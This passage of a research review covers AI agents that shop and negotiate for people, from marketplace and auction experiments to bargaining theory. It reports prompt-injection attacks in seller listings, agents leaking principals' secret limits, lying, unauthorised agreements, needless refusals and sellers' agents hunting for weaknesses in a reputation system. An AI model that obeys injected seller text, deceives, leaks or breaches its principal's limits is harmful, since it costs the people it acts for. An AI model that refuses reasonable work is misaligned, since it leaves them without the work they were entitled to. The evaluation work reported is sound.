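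The researchers added up these gains and compared the total with the optimum, in which every customer uses the cheapest business that meets all their requirements. When the directory gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the optimum. When the agents wrote their own queries and went through the results, the commercial models still did better than choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, but no better than choosing at random among restaurants that met every requirement.

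These totals leave out the businesses' earnings, so they don't measure efficiency.

Longer lists of search results made the customers worse off. Going from 3 results to 100 reduced their total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better.

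### Taking the first offer

Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists hurt because agents contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept whichever replies first. All the models they tested strongly favoured the first proposal. When three businesses responded, customers' agents chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions.

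Taking the first proposal harms the customer when a better one arrives a moment later, but not when all three are equally good. Over time, the bias toward first proposals could also change what businesses compete on, since a restaurant would gain more customers by answering faster than by lowering its prices or improving its food.

Using a mix of models from rival companies would not solve this problem, because every model showed the bias. A marketplace could remove the reward for speed by holding all proposals until a deadline and delivering them together. Agents might then favour whichever proposal is listed first, though most of the stronger models showed little preference for the top search result.

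### Dishonest sellers and reusable tactics

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put false or manipulative text in their descriptions. Some invented awards or customer reviews, and some warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, such as a fake system instruction to always choose the restaurant that posted it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of the manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although a strongly worded prompt injection worked on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the business that used prompt injection. Although Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation, it was also among the models most likely to accept the first proposal.

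A seller who finds a tactic that works on one agent can reuse it on every copy, as with the prompt injection in the MIT competition. Suppose 10,000 buyers use agents that each have some weakness worth $2 to a seller, and finding a tactic that exploits one costs $500 in trial conversations. The seller would lose money searching for a tactic that works on only one buyer's agent, but could take in $20,000 from a single $500 search if all the agents were copies.

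- If all the buyers use one model, the seller spends $500 and takes $20,000.
- If they are spread evenly over 100 unrelated agents, each tactic works on only 100 buyers and brings in $200. Searching for it isn't worthwhile, so the buyers lose nothing.
- If they are spread over five models, each tactic brings in $4,000. The seller pays for five searches, and the buyers still lose $20,000.

The protection therefore depends on how many buyers use each model. In this example, any model with more than 250 users is worth attacking, so a market split among a handful of large AI companies would be barely safer than one with a single supplier. If a tactic worked on only one copy in five because buyers gave different instructions, the threshold would rise to 1,250 users, which a popular model would still far exceed.

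Tactics can also carry over from one model to another. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested the same kinds of injected instructions on 17 open-weight models. The models followed the instructions in 5% to 57% of cases, and all 17 served their principals less well when the other side used this tactic. A diversity of models would reduce the damage from such a tactic but not eliminate it.

One advantage of a shared weakness is that the model's developer can fix every copy with a single update once someone notices the problem.

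These researchers wrote the manipulations themselves rather than having a seller search for a tactic and then reuse it, so they didn't measure how much effort it takes to find one. Sellers' agents may do some of the searching, however. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), a simulation of online shopping, found that sellers' agents looked for weaknesses in a reputation system without being prompted, most often in the early rounds, before buyers could learn from one another's experience.

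Individual buyers may have no reason to avoid the popular model. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites Kleinberg and Raghavan's theoretical result that everyone adopting the same algorithm can reduce total welfare, even if that algorithm is better than every alternative available to each adopter.

### From feigned desperation to simple persistence

Begging was one of the first tactics that researchers tested on language models. In 2024, Bianchi and colleagues built NegotiationArena, a set of three bargaining games, and had copies of GPT-4 play one another. They told some copies to fake desperation and "supplicate and beg to get more resources". These copies increased their payoffs by 20% against an ordinary GPT-4.

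Other copies were told to be sly and to insult their opponents. In a game about dividing $100, they got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner, but their average payoff was about the same as without the insults because more of the talks collapsed. Begging could exploit an opponent without the added risk of collapse.

Acting sad worked much less well in *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026), which extended Zhu's set-up to 350 products and gave each agent an emotion to act out. The experiment used older models, with the same one on both sides. Sad buyers got larger discounts than neutral buyers (10.0% compared with 8.6%) but reached a deal in fewer talks (6% compared with 15%). Angry buyers almost never reached a deal.

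The buyer's budget was below the seller's cost in half of that experiment's negotiations, so at most 50% should have ended in a sale. Even the neutral buyers therefore missed more than two thirds of the worthwhile deals.

Newer models have the opposite problem. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (May 2026), GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash bought products from a seller running on Gemini 3 Flash. The seller always opened above the buyer's maximum price, but a worthwhile deal was always possible. Nearly all the negotiations ended in a deal, but the buyers captured almost none of the surplus. GPT-4.1 mostly failed to bargain properly, while the other three negotiated diligently in about 90% of the tasks and still got poor prices.

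A market like this would have an excellent deal rate and efficiency close to 100%, yet the seller would get nearly all the gains just by opening with a high price, without begging or threats. When Microsoft made the sellers manipulative, buyers refused to deal with them more often. Buyers who engaged fared about as badly as before, since they were already gaining little.

The rules probably contributed to this result. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents running the same model play up to six rounds of Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-offer game, in which neither side can influence the other by making the first offer. When neither side knew the other's limit, Claude Opus 4.7 agents divided the surplus almost equally, and GPT-5.5 sellers got 56% of it.

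### What agents give away

Knowing a principal's limit helps the other side, and many agents simply state it. Liu had the 17 models represent people in refund and billing disputes, sales and similar cases. In one episode, an internet provider offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but mentioned that its client would accept anything from $145 up, and the provider paid $145.

The models disclosed the limit in 2% to 80% of episodes, depending on the model. All but one disclosed it more often than they broke it, so an agent that obeys a budget may still reveal it. Of all the agreements, 48% involved a breach of duty to the principal, such as revealing confidential information or accepting an offer without the required approval.

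Liu also measured how much the principal loses when the agent discloses its limit. The counterparty followed a fixed script, and if it learned the limit, it offered exactly that amount and refused to move. Liu added one sentence stating the limit to the first messages of agents on two models. The added sentence lowered the principal's share of the attainable gain by about 30 percentage points in talks that reached a deal both with and without it, and where the agent had not already disclosed its limit.

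Language-model counterparties exploit an advantage less than Liu's script does. In the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, a seller that knew the buyer's limit got less of the surplus than the buyer, who didn't know the seller's limit. The seller's share was 41% with GPT-5.5 and 28% with Claude Opus 4.7. Agents that didn't know the other side's limit opened with bolder offers, often beyond what the other side could accept, while informed agents started closer to a reasonable price. This gives principals little protection, because a seller could add a few lines of ordinary code that hold the price at any limit the buyer reveals.

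Some models avoid leaking secrets by refusing too many requests. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models on tasks such as selling a used car for someone who had set a secret minimum price. Nine failed their principals in fewer than 20% of cases, through both leaks and unnecessary refusals. Three hardly ever leaked but failed in more than half, mostly because they refused reasonable requests, such as summarising the principal's own notes.

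An agent can also reveal what its principal would pay without mentioning a number. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, gave shopping agents descriptions of people who wanted headphones, from a budget-conscious student to a wealthy enthusiast. Each description stood for a maximum price between $50 and $500. Another model then estimated that price from the agent's conversation with a seller. Its estimates rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar of the true maximum, with an average error of $48.

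Deleting the personal details from the conversations barely helped, and the estimates still rose by 93 cents per dollar. An agent's questions and the features it prioritizes reveal enough about its principal to inform the estimates. When the agent instead received a number and a strict order to keep it secret, the estimates rose by only 21 cents per dollar. However, the researchers wrote the descriptions to suggest particular price levels, and real people's descriptions may be less informative.

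Sellers can also reuse this kind of leak, because they have to learn only once how a given model shops for rich and poor customers.

### Limits outside the model, and other remedies

The simplest remedy for overspending is a payment system that rejects anything above the user's limit, whatever the agent has agreed to. Google's payment protocol for agents, which Bansal and colleagues mention, uses cryptographically signed "Mandates" to authorise purchases. A signed limit of $500 would have stopped the $900 iPhone purchase, and a similar check on the seller's side could block sales below cost.

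A spending limit does not stop an agent from overpaying within that limit. Most of the buyers in Microsoft's test would have lost nearly as much with a cap, because they conceded almost the whole range between the seller's limit and their own. Users who set a generous cap for convenience may also overpay more if the agent can see the cap.

Liu tested a guard of this kind on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. The guard was ordinary code that checked each binding step, and it removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements. It had no effect on leaks because it didn't read the agent's messages. The share of episodes in which the agent served its principal properly did not rise significantly.

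Another approach is to set every price with a fixed formula and use the language model only to write the messages. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes such a system, based on the concession rule of Faratin and colleagues. A developer could then keep the limit out of the model's context, so the model could not disclose it. But a counterparty may be able to work out the limit from the pattern of offers, and if many principals use the same formula, it only has to do so once.

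Better instructions have limited benefits. Telling agents to advocate for their users increased GPT-5.4's share of the surplus in Microsoft's marketplace by 12 percentage points, the largest improvement of any model, but barely changed GPT-4.1's. Li and Shi wrote seven rules on loyalty, but found that reducing leaks tended to increase unnecessary refusals. When Liu gave the same rules to Qwen3.5-9B, the agent committed fewer breaches, but its deal rate fell from 59% to 26%. Across a whole market, that would mean less exploitation but many more failed negotiations.

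Instructions can't prevent the kind of leak that Alavi and Nozari found, because an agent that shops well for its principal makes choices that reveal what the principal can afford. Alavi and Nozari propose hiding customers behind an intermediary, rotating their profiles or pooling them with other people's. All three would make the agent's choices less personal. Jiaxin Pei, one of Zhu's co-authors, told Stanford HAI that people should perhaps use shopping agents only to search for information, which avoids most of these risks by giving up delegation.

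Developers can also train a model to bargain. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewarded a mid-sized buyer model for the surplus it captured and penalised it for exceeding its budget. After training, it captured more surplus than models over ten times its size and remained effective against hostile sellers it had not met in training. They trained only the buyer, against a seller that did not learn, so its success is weak evidence of what would happen in a market where both sides had the same training.

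## Language models measured against bargaining theory and trained negotiators

Ranking language models against one another shows only which bargains best, so judging whether any of them bargains well requires an outside standard. Two are available: what rational parties would do, which economists can work out for some games, and how trained human negotiators perform.

### Why well-informed parties should settle at once

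In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two parties take turns proposing how to divide a surplus. Whoever refuses an offer makes the next one, but every round of delay makes a deal worth less. Let *p* be the fraction of a deal's value that the first proposer keeps after one round of delay, and *r* the same fraction for the responder. If both parties know these numbers and the size of the surplus, only one equilibrium is free of empty threats. The first proposer asks for this share, and the responder accepts at once:

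(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*)

Suppose the bicycle's seller and buyer have a surplus of 40 to divide, and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal to each of them by 10%, so *p* and *r* are both 0.9. The proposer's share is 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. If the seller makes the first offer, the seller therefore asks for about 81, which gives the seller 21 and the buyer 19. The buyer could refuse and claim 21 in the next round, but that would be worth only 19 today. If the seller asked for more, the buyer would refuse, and the seller would get 19 a round later, worth 17 today. Both can see in advance that settling in the third round would destroy 19% of the surplus.

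Impatience greatly weakens a party. If each round of delay leaves the seller with 90% of the value and the buyer with only 40%, a seller who makes the first offer gets 94% of the surplus. The two still agree immediately, so delay or breakdown in such a game means that somebody lacks information or has made a mistake.

### A supply contract with hidden demand

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu had language models play a version of this game with one piece of private information. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether consumers will want about 80 units or about 40, and the seller considers the two equally likely. The agents alternate offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

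Both agents know how much of a deal's value each side loses when agreement is delayed. In one setting, the buyer and seller each keep 90% of the value per round. In the others, one of them is less patient, with either the buyer keeping 70% or 40%, or the seller keeping 40%.

The best contract covers 80 units if demand is high, for an expected surplus of about $2,160, and 40 units if demand is low, for about $960. A worthwhile deal therefore always exists, unlike in the setting of Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. Bargaining is still difficult because a buyer with high demand may pretend to have low demand to get a better price.

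The standard prediction for such games is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Each party's moves must be its best choice given its beliefs, and it must update those beliefs logically from the moves it sees. Here, the equilibrium works as follows:

- If the buyer opens, the quantity in its offer reveals its demand, and the seller accepts in the first round. A very impatient low-demand buyer orders slightly fewer than 40 units, because a high-demand buyer would lose too much by copying that order.
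- If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts. A low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts in the second round.

The talks last 1.25 rounds on average, and the parties capture 96.4% of the possible surplus after the cost of delay. Liang and Xu took the seller-first prediction from earlier work on supply chains and derived the buyer-first prediction themselves, but did not show that it is the only equilibrium.

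### How far the models fell short

In the main experiment, nine models each negotiated 240 times against a copy of themselves, so the table contains only self-play results. Its efficiency column leaves out the cost of delay.

| Model | Rounds to agree | Efficiency before delay | Deals in which a side accepted a loss | Buyer's share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.68 | 98.2% | 0% | 38% |
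| GPT-5-mini | 2.43 | 94.0% | 0% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.40 | 84.6% | 36.2% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.31 | 99.8% | 0% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.11 | 99.1% | 0% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.45 | 98.7% | 2.9% | 44% |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.75 | 98.7% | 0% | 91% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.26 | 96.1% | 1.7% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.48 | 89.8% | 20.0% | 53% |

Not counting the cost of delay, the agents realised 95.4% of the possible surplus. Of the other 4.6 percentage points, 2.9 were lost to contracts for the wrong quantity, 1.1 to failed talks and 0.6 to deals that one side accepted at a loss.

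Delay reduced efficiency far more. Negotiations took 2.98 rounds on average, which removed another 29 points and left efficiency at 66.2%. Delay also changed the ranking. Qwen3-Max fell from 98.7% to 50.8%, the lowest score, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash finished highest with 79.3%.

Hidden demand explains little of this delay. Buyers who opened asked for 78 units on average when demand was high and 42 when it was low, which revealed their demand as the theory predicts. Their talks should then have ended in the first round, but they averaged 2.97 rounds. Sellers who opened asked for about 60 units, which suits neither kind of buyer, yet their talks averaged only slightly more, at 2.99 rounds. The agents were presumably haggling over the payment. The prompts may have encouraged this by telling both agents that the proposer gets the larger share, which gave them a reason to refuse an offer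 and make the next one.

Real agents can exchange offers in seconds, so a loss of 10% to 60% of a deal's value per round serves as a stress test rather than an estimate of commercial losses. When Liang and Xu removed every mention of delay costs, the talks lengthened from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds, and efficiency before delay costs did not change significantly. The agents therefore respond to time pressure, but much less than rational parties would.

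Only 24 of the 2,160 negotiations failed, and 22 of those were between copies of GPT-4o-mini. Every agent in the MIT competition also ran on GPT-4o-mini, and about a third of the chair negotiations there failed. The model's weakness may explain some of those failures. It can't explain all of them, because GPT-4o-mini failed in only 9% of its supply negotiations, where both agents had the payoff formulas and no entrant had told them to be ruthless.

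Deals accepted at a loss barely reduced efficiency, since most of what one side lost went to the other, but they could be costly for a principal. In one case, a buyer's agent offered $2,400 for 40 units it could expect to resell for $2,161, and reasoned that this left "a small profit margin". Most such deals came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models in the test that don't reason step by step before answering. Ordinary code that checks each contract could prevent such deals, as it could the budget breaches in simulated consumer markets.

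### Value passed to the other side

A party can also do badly by giving up surplus that its position should have won. When the seller was patient and the buyer very impatient, buyers got 40% of the surplus, compared with 13% in equilibrium. With the roles reversed, they got 71%, compared with 91% in equilibrium. All nine models settled closer to an even split than the equilibrium, so the agents in the stronger position conceded 20 to 27 percentage points.

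Self-play can't show whether Qwen3-Max's 91% share as a buyer came from skilful buying or weak selling. Another 1,440 negotiations, which paired the three companies' best models with one another, showed which it was.

| Model | As buyer, against a copy | As buyer, against the other two | As seller, against a copy | As seller, against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 55% | 62% | 43% |
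| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 67% | 46% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91% | 60% | 9% | 27% |

Qwen3-Max is a weak seller. In a market where everyone used it, sellers would lose nearly all the surplus to buyers, even though neither side had a better agent. The MIT competition and the car sale could not detect this kind of bias toward one side that all the agents share.

Total surplus hardly depended on whether the two agents were the same model. After accounting for delay, the three models realised 65.3% of the available surplus against their own copies and 65.1% against one another. Before accounting for delay, the mixed pairs did slightly worse (96.8% compared with 98.9%), almost entirely because of the negotiations in which Qwen3-Max was the seller.

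The announced cost of delay affected how agents split a deal's value far more than the models' capability did. This gives principals a reason to exaggerate their patience. As sellers who really lost 30% of a deal's value per round, seven of the nine models earned more on average when the prompts put the loss at 10%. But the prompts gave both agents that figure as fact. In an open market, every principal could make the same claim, and counterparties would have good reason to ignore it.

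### Fifteen thousand price negotiations

On December 5, 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* reported that Yale researchers had compared five leading models, but it did not name the models or the study. The description matches *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in April. That paper tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3, but newer models have since overtaken all five.

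Each model bargained as both buyer and seller with every model, including itself, over the same 600 product listings from Craigslist and Amazon. In 400 cases the buyer's limit was above the seller's, and in the other 200 no price could benefit both sides. The agents did not know which kind they faced. The seller always named the first price, and the talks could last up to ten rounds with no penalty for delay.

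The o3 model captured the largest share of the surplus in both roles, 47% as a buyer and 77% as a seller, and also had the highest deal rate in each. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second on surplus, with 45% as a buyer and 73% as a seller.

The two leaders sold in different ways. o3 opened at three times its cost, while the other sellers opened at about twice theirs. It then made the largest concessions in each round. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened at an ordinary price but conceded the least, and it closed the smallest share of worthwhile sales of any seller (92%). As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest but had the lowest deal rate (86%) and got only 24% of the surplus.

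Bergemann and colleagues attribute o3's success to opening high and then conceding enough to close the sale. But with only five models, they can't separate the effect of o3's opening price from the effects of its other differences. Giving one model several opening rules would be a better test.

Two copies of o3 closed 99% of their worthwhile sales, whereas copies of HardHeaded, the tough tournament winner, sometimes reached no deal. Across all five models, pairs of the same model closed 95.4% of worthwhile sales and pairs of different models closed 93.5%. Each model appears equally often in both figures, so differences in overall ability cancel out. Pairing a model with its own copy therefore raised the closing rate by about two percentage points, and more than half of that gain came from DeepSeek-V3.

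The division of the surplus changed much more. Sellers using o3 took 68% of it when buyers also used o3, and 88% when buyers used Gemini 2.5 Flash. An all-o3 market would still favour sellers, but buyers and sellers who both used DeepSeek-V3 split the surplus almost evenly.

A strong bargainer can also push through sales that reduce total value, because the item goes to a buyer who values it less than the seller does. In cases where no worthwhile sale existed, o3 buyers got GPT-4.1 to sell below its limit 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5% of the time. This never happened when o3 bargained with a copy of itself.

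### GPT-5 against business students

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who had just completed a negotiation course. Several of the researchers are also at Yale, but the study shares no authors with the 15,000-negotiation one. *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs* identifies the students as Yale MBAs. The negotiations were adapted business-school cases with private instructions and at most six rounds.

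In a property sale where the two sides negotiated only the price, GPT-5 took 60% of the surplus and the students 40%, across 68 completed deals. The students were always the sellers, and the study has no results for students negotiating this sale with one another, so part of GPT-5's lead could come from its role as buyer.

The students did about as well as GPT-5 in a job negotiation over seven issues, including salary, start date and location. They took 54% of the surplus across 40 completed deals, a lead that could be due to chance. They had just received coaching on this kind of negotiation, while GPT-5 had software that made it track the other side's aims and plan each round.

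A second job negotiation measured how much value two similar negotiators create together. On a normalised scale, 23 pairs of students averaged 0.87. Pairs of GPT-5 agents averaged 0.96, compared with 0.80 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The planning software raised Opus to 0.90 and Flash to 0.86, while GPT-5 barely changed. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the researchers had excluded any model that failed to complete the same case in a trial.

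When the 13 models in the final pool negotiated with one another, they also differed in ways that their earnings would not reveal:

- **Honesty.** Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of 40%, compared with 11% for Grok 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23% when several issues were open but 50% when only the price was, perhaps because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check.
- **Arithmetic.** GPT-5.2's calculations were correct every time, while GPT-4.1's were correct in only 5% of cases.
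- **Closing deals.** Deal rates ran from 79% for ERNIE-4.5 to 96.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.
- **Recording deals.** About a third of the final outputs from the two Claude 4.5 models did not follow the required format, often because the model had added an explanation to otherwise correct terms. In a real market, a contract could fail for this reason after both sides had agreed.

Models that lied more than their opponents got larger shares of the surplus, but the effect was small. If lie rates run from 0 to 1, the difference between never lying and always lying corresponds to only about 3 percentage points. A business that depends on repeat customers might lose more than that once they noticed the lies.

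### Whether skill enlarges the total

Better bargaining can increase the two sides' combined gain by closing deals that would otherwise fail, or by finding terms that help one side a lot and hurt the other only a little. It can't do so when a sale is certain and only the price is open. The supply contracts and the Yale price negotiations can be used to estimate how much of an upgrade's benefit remains once everyone has upgraded.

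The table gives the average result for a principal who buys half the time and sells half the time. The supply figures are profits before subtracting the cost of delay. The price figures are percentages of the possible surplus in worthwhile sales, with failed talks counted as zero.

| Upgrade | Nobody upgrades | Principal upgrades alone | Only the counterparty upgrades | Both upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
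| GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 (supply contract) | $716 | $878 | $621 | $767 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to o3 (price only) | 44% | 66% | 28% | 50% |

Principals gain by upgrading whatever the other side does, so they would tend to converge on the stronger model. A principal who upgrades alone gains $162 per supply contract, but the gain shrinks to $51 when both sides upgrade. About a third of the private advantage is therefore extra value, before subtracting the price of the better model. In the price negotiations, the share is about a quarter, which is probably an overestimate because the additional sales that o3 closes are likely to have little surplus.

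Some bargaining skills win more for one side but reduce the total surplus. Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small model, on transcripts of a stronger model bargaining with itself. As a buyer facing GPT-4.1, the trained model won 45% of the surplus in completed deals, up from 23%, but its deal rate fell from 97% to 72%. When failed talks are counted as zero, the buyer's average share of the possible surplus rose from 23% to 32%, while the seller's fell from 75% to 40%. A buyer who cared only about their own result would choose the trained agent, although the seller would lose almost four times as much as the buyer gained.

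The same training made the model a worse seller. It closed only 49% of its worthwhile sales, and its principal's average share fell from 38% to 29%. In a second stage of training, the model practised against GPT-4.1. This raised its deal rate as a buyer back to 96% but cut its share of the surplus in completed deals to 22%, almost exactly where it had started.

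## What agents know and which rules they trade under

Better models and training change the agents themselves. Whoever runs a market can also change what the agents know about one another and the rules they trade under.

### Telling everyone the limits

In a double auction, both buyers and sellers name prices. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, ran small ones with ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Each had three buyers and three sellers, all copies of one model, with one unit each to trade and a single round:

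1. Every buyer submits a bid no higher than its limit and every seller an ask no lower than its own. Nobody sees the other prices.
2. The auction ranks the bids from highest to lowest and the asks from lowest to highest, and pairs them in that order.
3. A pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the ask. The auction stops at the first pair that fails.

Agents traded in the same 30 markets under three levels of disclosure. At the lowest level, they knew only their own limit. At the middle level, they also saw how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, but not the actual values or costs. At the highest level, they saw everyone's exact limits.

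| Model | Efficiency with rankings | Efficiency with exact limits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Nine of the ten models, all but Gemini 3.7 Flash, did worse with exact limits than with rankings. The auction still paired buyers and sellers who could have realised over 99% of the surplus, but their bids no longer reached the asking prices. With exact limits, sellers on all ten models set asking prices further above their costs, and buyers on nine models bid further below their values.

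For example, suppose three buyers will pay up to 100, 90 and 80, and three sellers will accept at least 20, 30 and 40. All three sales are worthwhile and together create a surplus of 180. Agents who don't know one another's limits might each try for a margin of 20. The buyers then bid 80, 70 and 60, the sellers ask 40, 50 and 60, and every pair trades at 60.

Once the agents know all six limits, they can see that any price from 40 to 80 would be acceptable to everyone, but the sellers want a price near the top of that range and the buyers one near the bottom. If every seller asks 75 and every buyer bids 45, nothing sells and the whole 180 is lost, although nobody has misjudged anyone's limit.

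Traders have less to bargain over when the range of prices acceptable to all of them is narrow. If the third buyer would pay only 45, only prices between 40 and 45 would suit all six traders. The results fit this explanation. Exact limits reduced the number of sales for nine models in markets where the least valuable worthwhile sale created a surplus of 35 to 50. In markets where that surplus was only 2 to 8, several models completed more sales than before.

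Mixing models did not prevent the failures. Erdogan and colleagues also ran auctions in which the buyers used one model and the sellers another, and all six pairings of four models lost between 4.9 and 14.6 percentage points when the agents learned the exact limits.

Each side still has a reason to want the information, because its share of the realised surplus rose when it alone learned the exact limits. Both sides might therefore pay for data that leaves them worse off once everyone has it.

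The experiment is limited because the models ran with low reasoning effort and agents had no second round in which to correct a price that had lost them a sale. The margins of error also cover only differences between markets, not variation in a model's answers to the same prompt.

### Two-party talks

Erdogan and colleagues had a buyer and a seller bargain over a single item, taking turns for two, four or six messages. There was always a price that would suit both. With six messages, two copies of Grok 4.7 reached a deal in 80% of talks when they knew only that such a price existed, and in 100% when they knew the exact limits. With four messages, the same added information raised GPT-5.1's deal rate from 70% to 93%.

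The extra deals were lopsided. Grok 4.7 sellers who made the first offer took 98.7% of the surplus even in the six-message talks, while those who responded to a buyer's first offer took 17.4%. Other models moved closer to an even split when they had more time to talk. Seven of the ten models improved on a score that rewards both agreement and an even division.

Agents that know each other's exact values can also reach a deal with a smaller total gain when they have several goods to exchange. Suppose Ana has three jars of honey and Ben has three jars of jam. Each jar of honey is worth 45 to Ana and 95 to Ben, and each jar of jam is worth 55 to Ana and 5 to Ben. Swapping everything gains Ana 30 and Ben 270, for a total of 300. If Ana's agent knows Ben's values, it can offer one jar of honey for all three jars of jam. Ben still gains 80 and may well accept, Ana gains 120, and the total falls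 to 200. An agent that knew only that Ben prefers honey could not tell whether he would accept that offer.

In swaps with two goods, exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's efficiency from 97.7% to 90.8%. They raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%, because it found more of the good swaps it had been missing. With ten goods, there were far more possible swaps, and nine of the ten models did better with exact values.

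### Why disclosure does not cure failed sales

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, worthwhile sales fail because of private information. The theorem doesn't imply that any particular procedure will work once the limits are public, so these auctions don't contradict it, although they seem to.

The bicycle's seller will accept at least 60, and its buyer will pay up to 100. In a sealed auction, each names a price. If both name 80, they trade, and neither could do better by changing only its own price. The same is true if both name 65 or both name 95. Agents that know both limits therefore know which prices are possible, but not which one the other side will name.

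Suppose each agent either insists on 35 of the surplus of 40 or yields and accepts as little as 5. An insistent seller asks 95 and a yielding one asks 65, while an insistent buyer bids 65 and a yielding one bids 95. If both insist, there is no sale. If both yield, they trade at 80 and gain 20 each.

This is the Hawk–Dove pattern again. In one equilibrium, each agent insists three quarters of the time, so 9/16 of the sales fail and efficiency is 44%. Each side gains 8.75 on average, less than half of what it would get if both named 80, but neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour. If they insisted on 39 instead of 35, about 90% of the sales would fail in the corresponding equilibrium.

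Public limits thus remove one obstacle, but agents still have to settle on a price. The theorem and the auctions are consistent if the market also gives agents a way to do that. One way is to take turns, since an agent that has received an offer no longer has to guess what the other side will name. Another would be a shared convention, such as always naming the midpoint, which agents might develop over repeated rounds.

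In some of the two-good swaps, Erdogan and colleagues also used a third copy of the model as a mediator. They gave it the exact values and told it to maximise the total gain. It proposed a swap, which each agent could accept or refuse in private. The total gain came close to the maximum for all four models tested. When the agents negotiated directly over the same goods, exact values gave worse results than rankings did. The mediator had a different goal from the agents as well as different information, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

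### Holding out without knowing the limits

Agents can also stall when they know only their own limits. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) recreated a market experiment that economist Vernon Smith ran with human traders and published in 1962. The experiment used a continuous double auction, the format that stock exchanges use, in which traders keep improving on the best bid and ask and trade as soon as the two meet.

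Eleven buyers and eleven sellers traded for five rounds. GPT-5.4 agents realised between 36% and 67% of the possible surplus in each round, compared with 79% to 91% for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Most agents improved the standing price one cent at a time. GPT-5.4 agents usually waited until the gap between bid and ask had almost closed, and the round often ended before that happened. A longer round might have produced more sales, but the 300-turn limit already allowed about 14 turns per trader.

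Prices approached the level at which supply equals demand much faster among Smith's human traders than among the AI agents. By the fifth round, the human traders' prices deviated from that level by 3.5%, compared with 11.7% for GPT-5.4 mini and 15.6% for GPT-5.4.

The GPT-5.4 mini agents also shared a bias towards sellers. Supply and demand were symmetric around $2.00, so neither side had an advantage, but the average price started at $2.33 and was still $2.13 in the last round. Buyers often raised their bids by more than 25 cents, while sellers nearly always lowered their asking prices by one cent.

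### The same agents under five rules

In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) tested trading rules while keeping the traders and their price limits fixed. Four buyers would pay up to 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers would accept at least 30, 45, 65 and 85. Together, they could gain at most 120 in a round, from three sales.

- **Call market.** Everyone submits a sealed price, and the market pairs the highest bids with the lowest asks, as in the auctions above.
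- **Continuous double auction.** Agents act once each, in random order, and can accept a standing offer or post their own.
- **Posted offers.** Sellers post fixed prices, and each buyer picks one or passes.
- **Posted bids.** Buyers post the prices, and each seller picks one or passes.
- **Bargaining in pairs.** The market pairs buyers and sellers at random. Each names one price, and they trade if the prices meet.

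| Efficiency | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92% | 98% | 64% | 100% | 89% |
| Continuous double auction | 80% | 89% | 81% | 35% | 72% |
| Posted offers | 68% | 75% | 55% | 68% | 67% |
| Posted bids | 68% | 86% | 51% | 60% | 66% |
| Bargaining in pairs | 54% | 57% | 33% | 81% | 56% |

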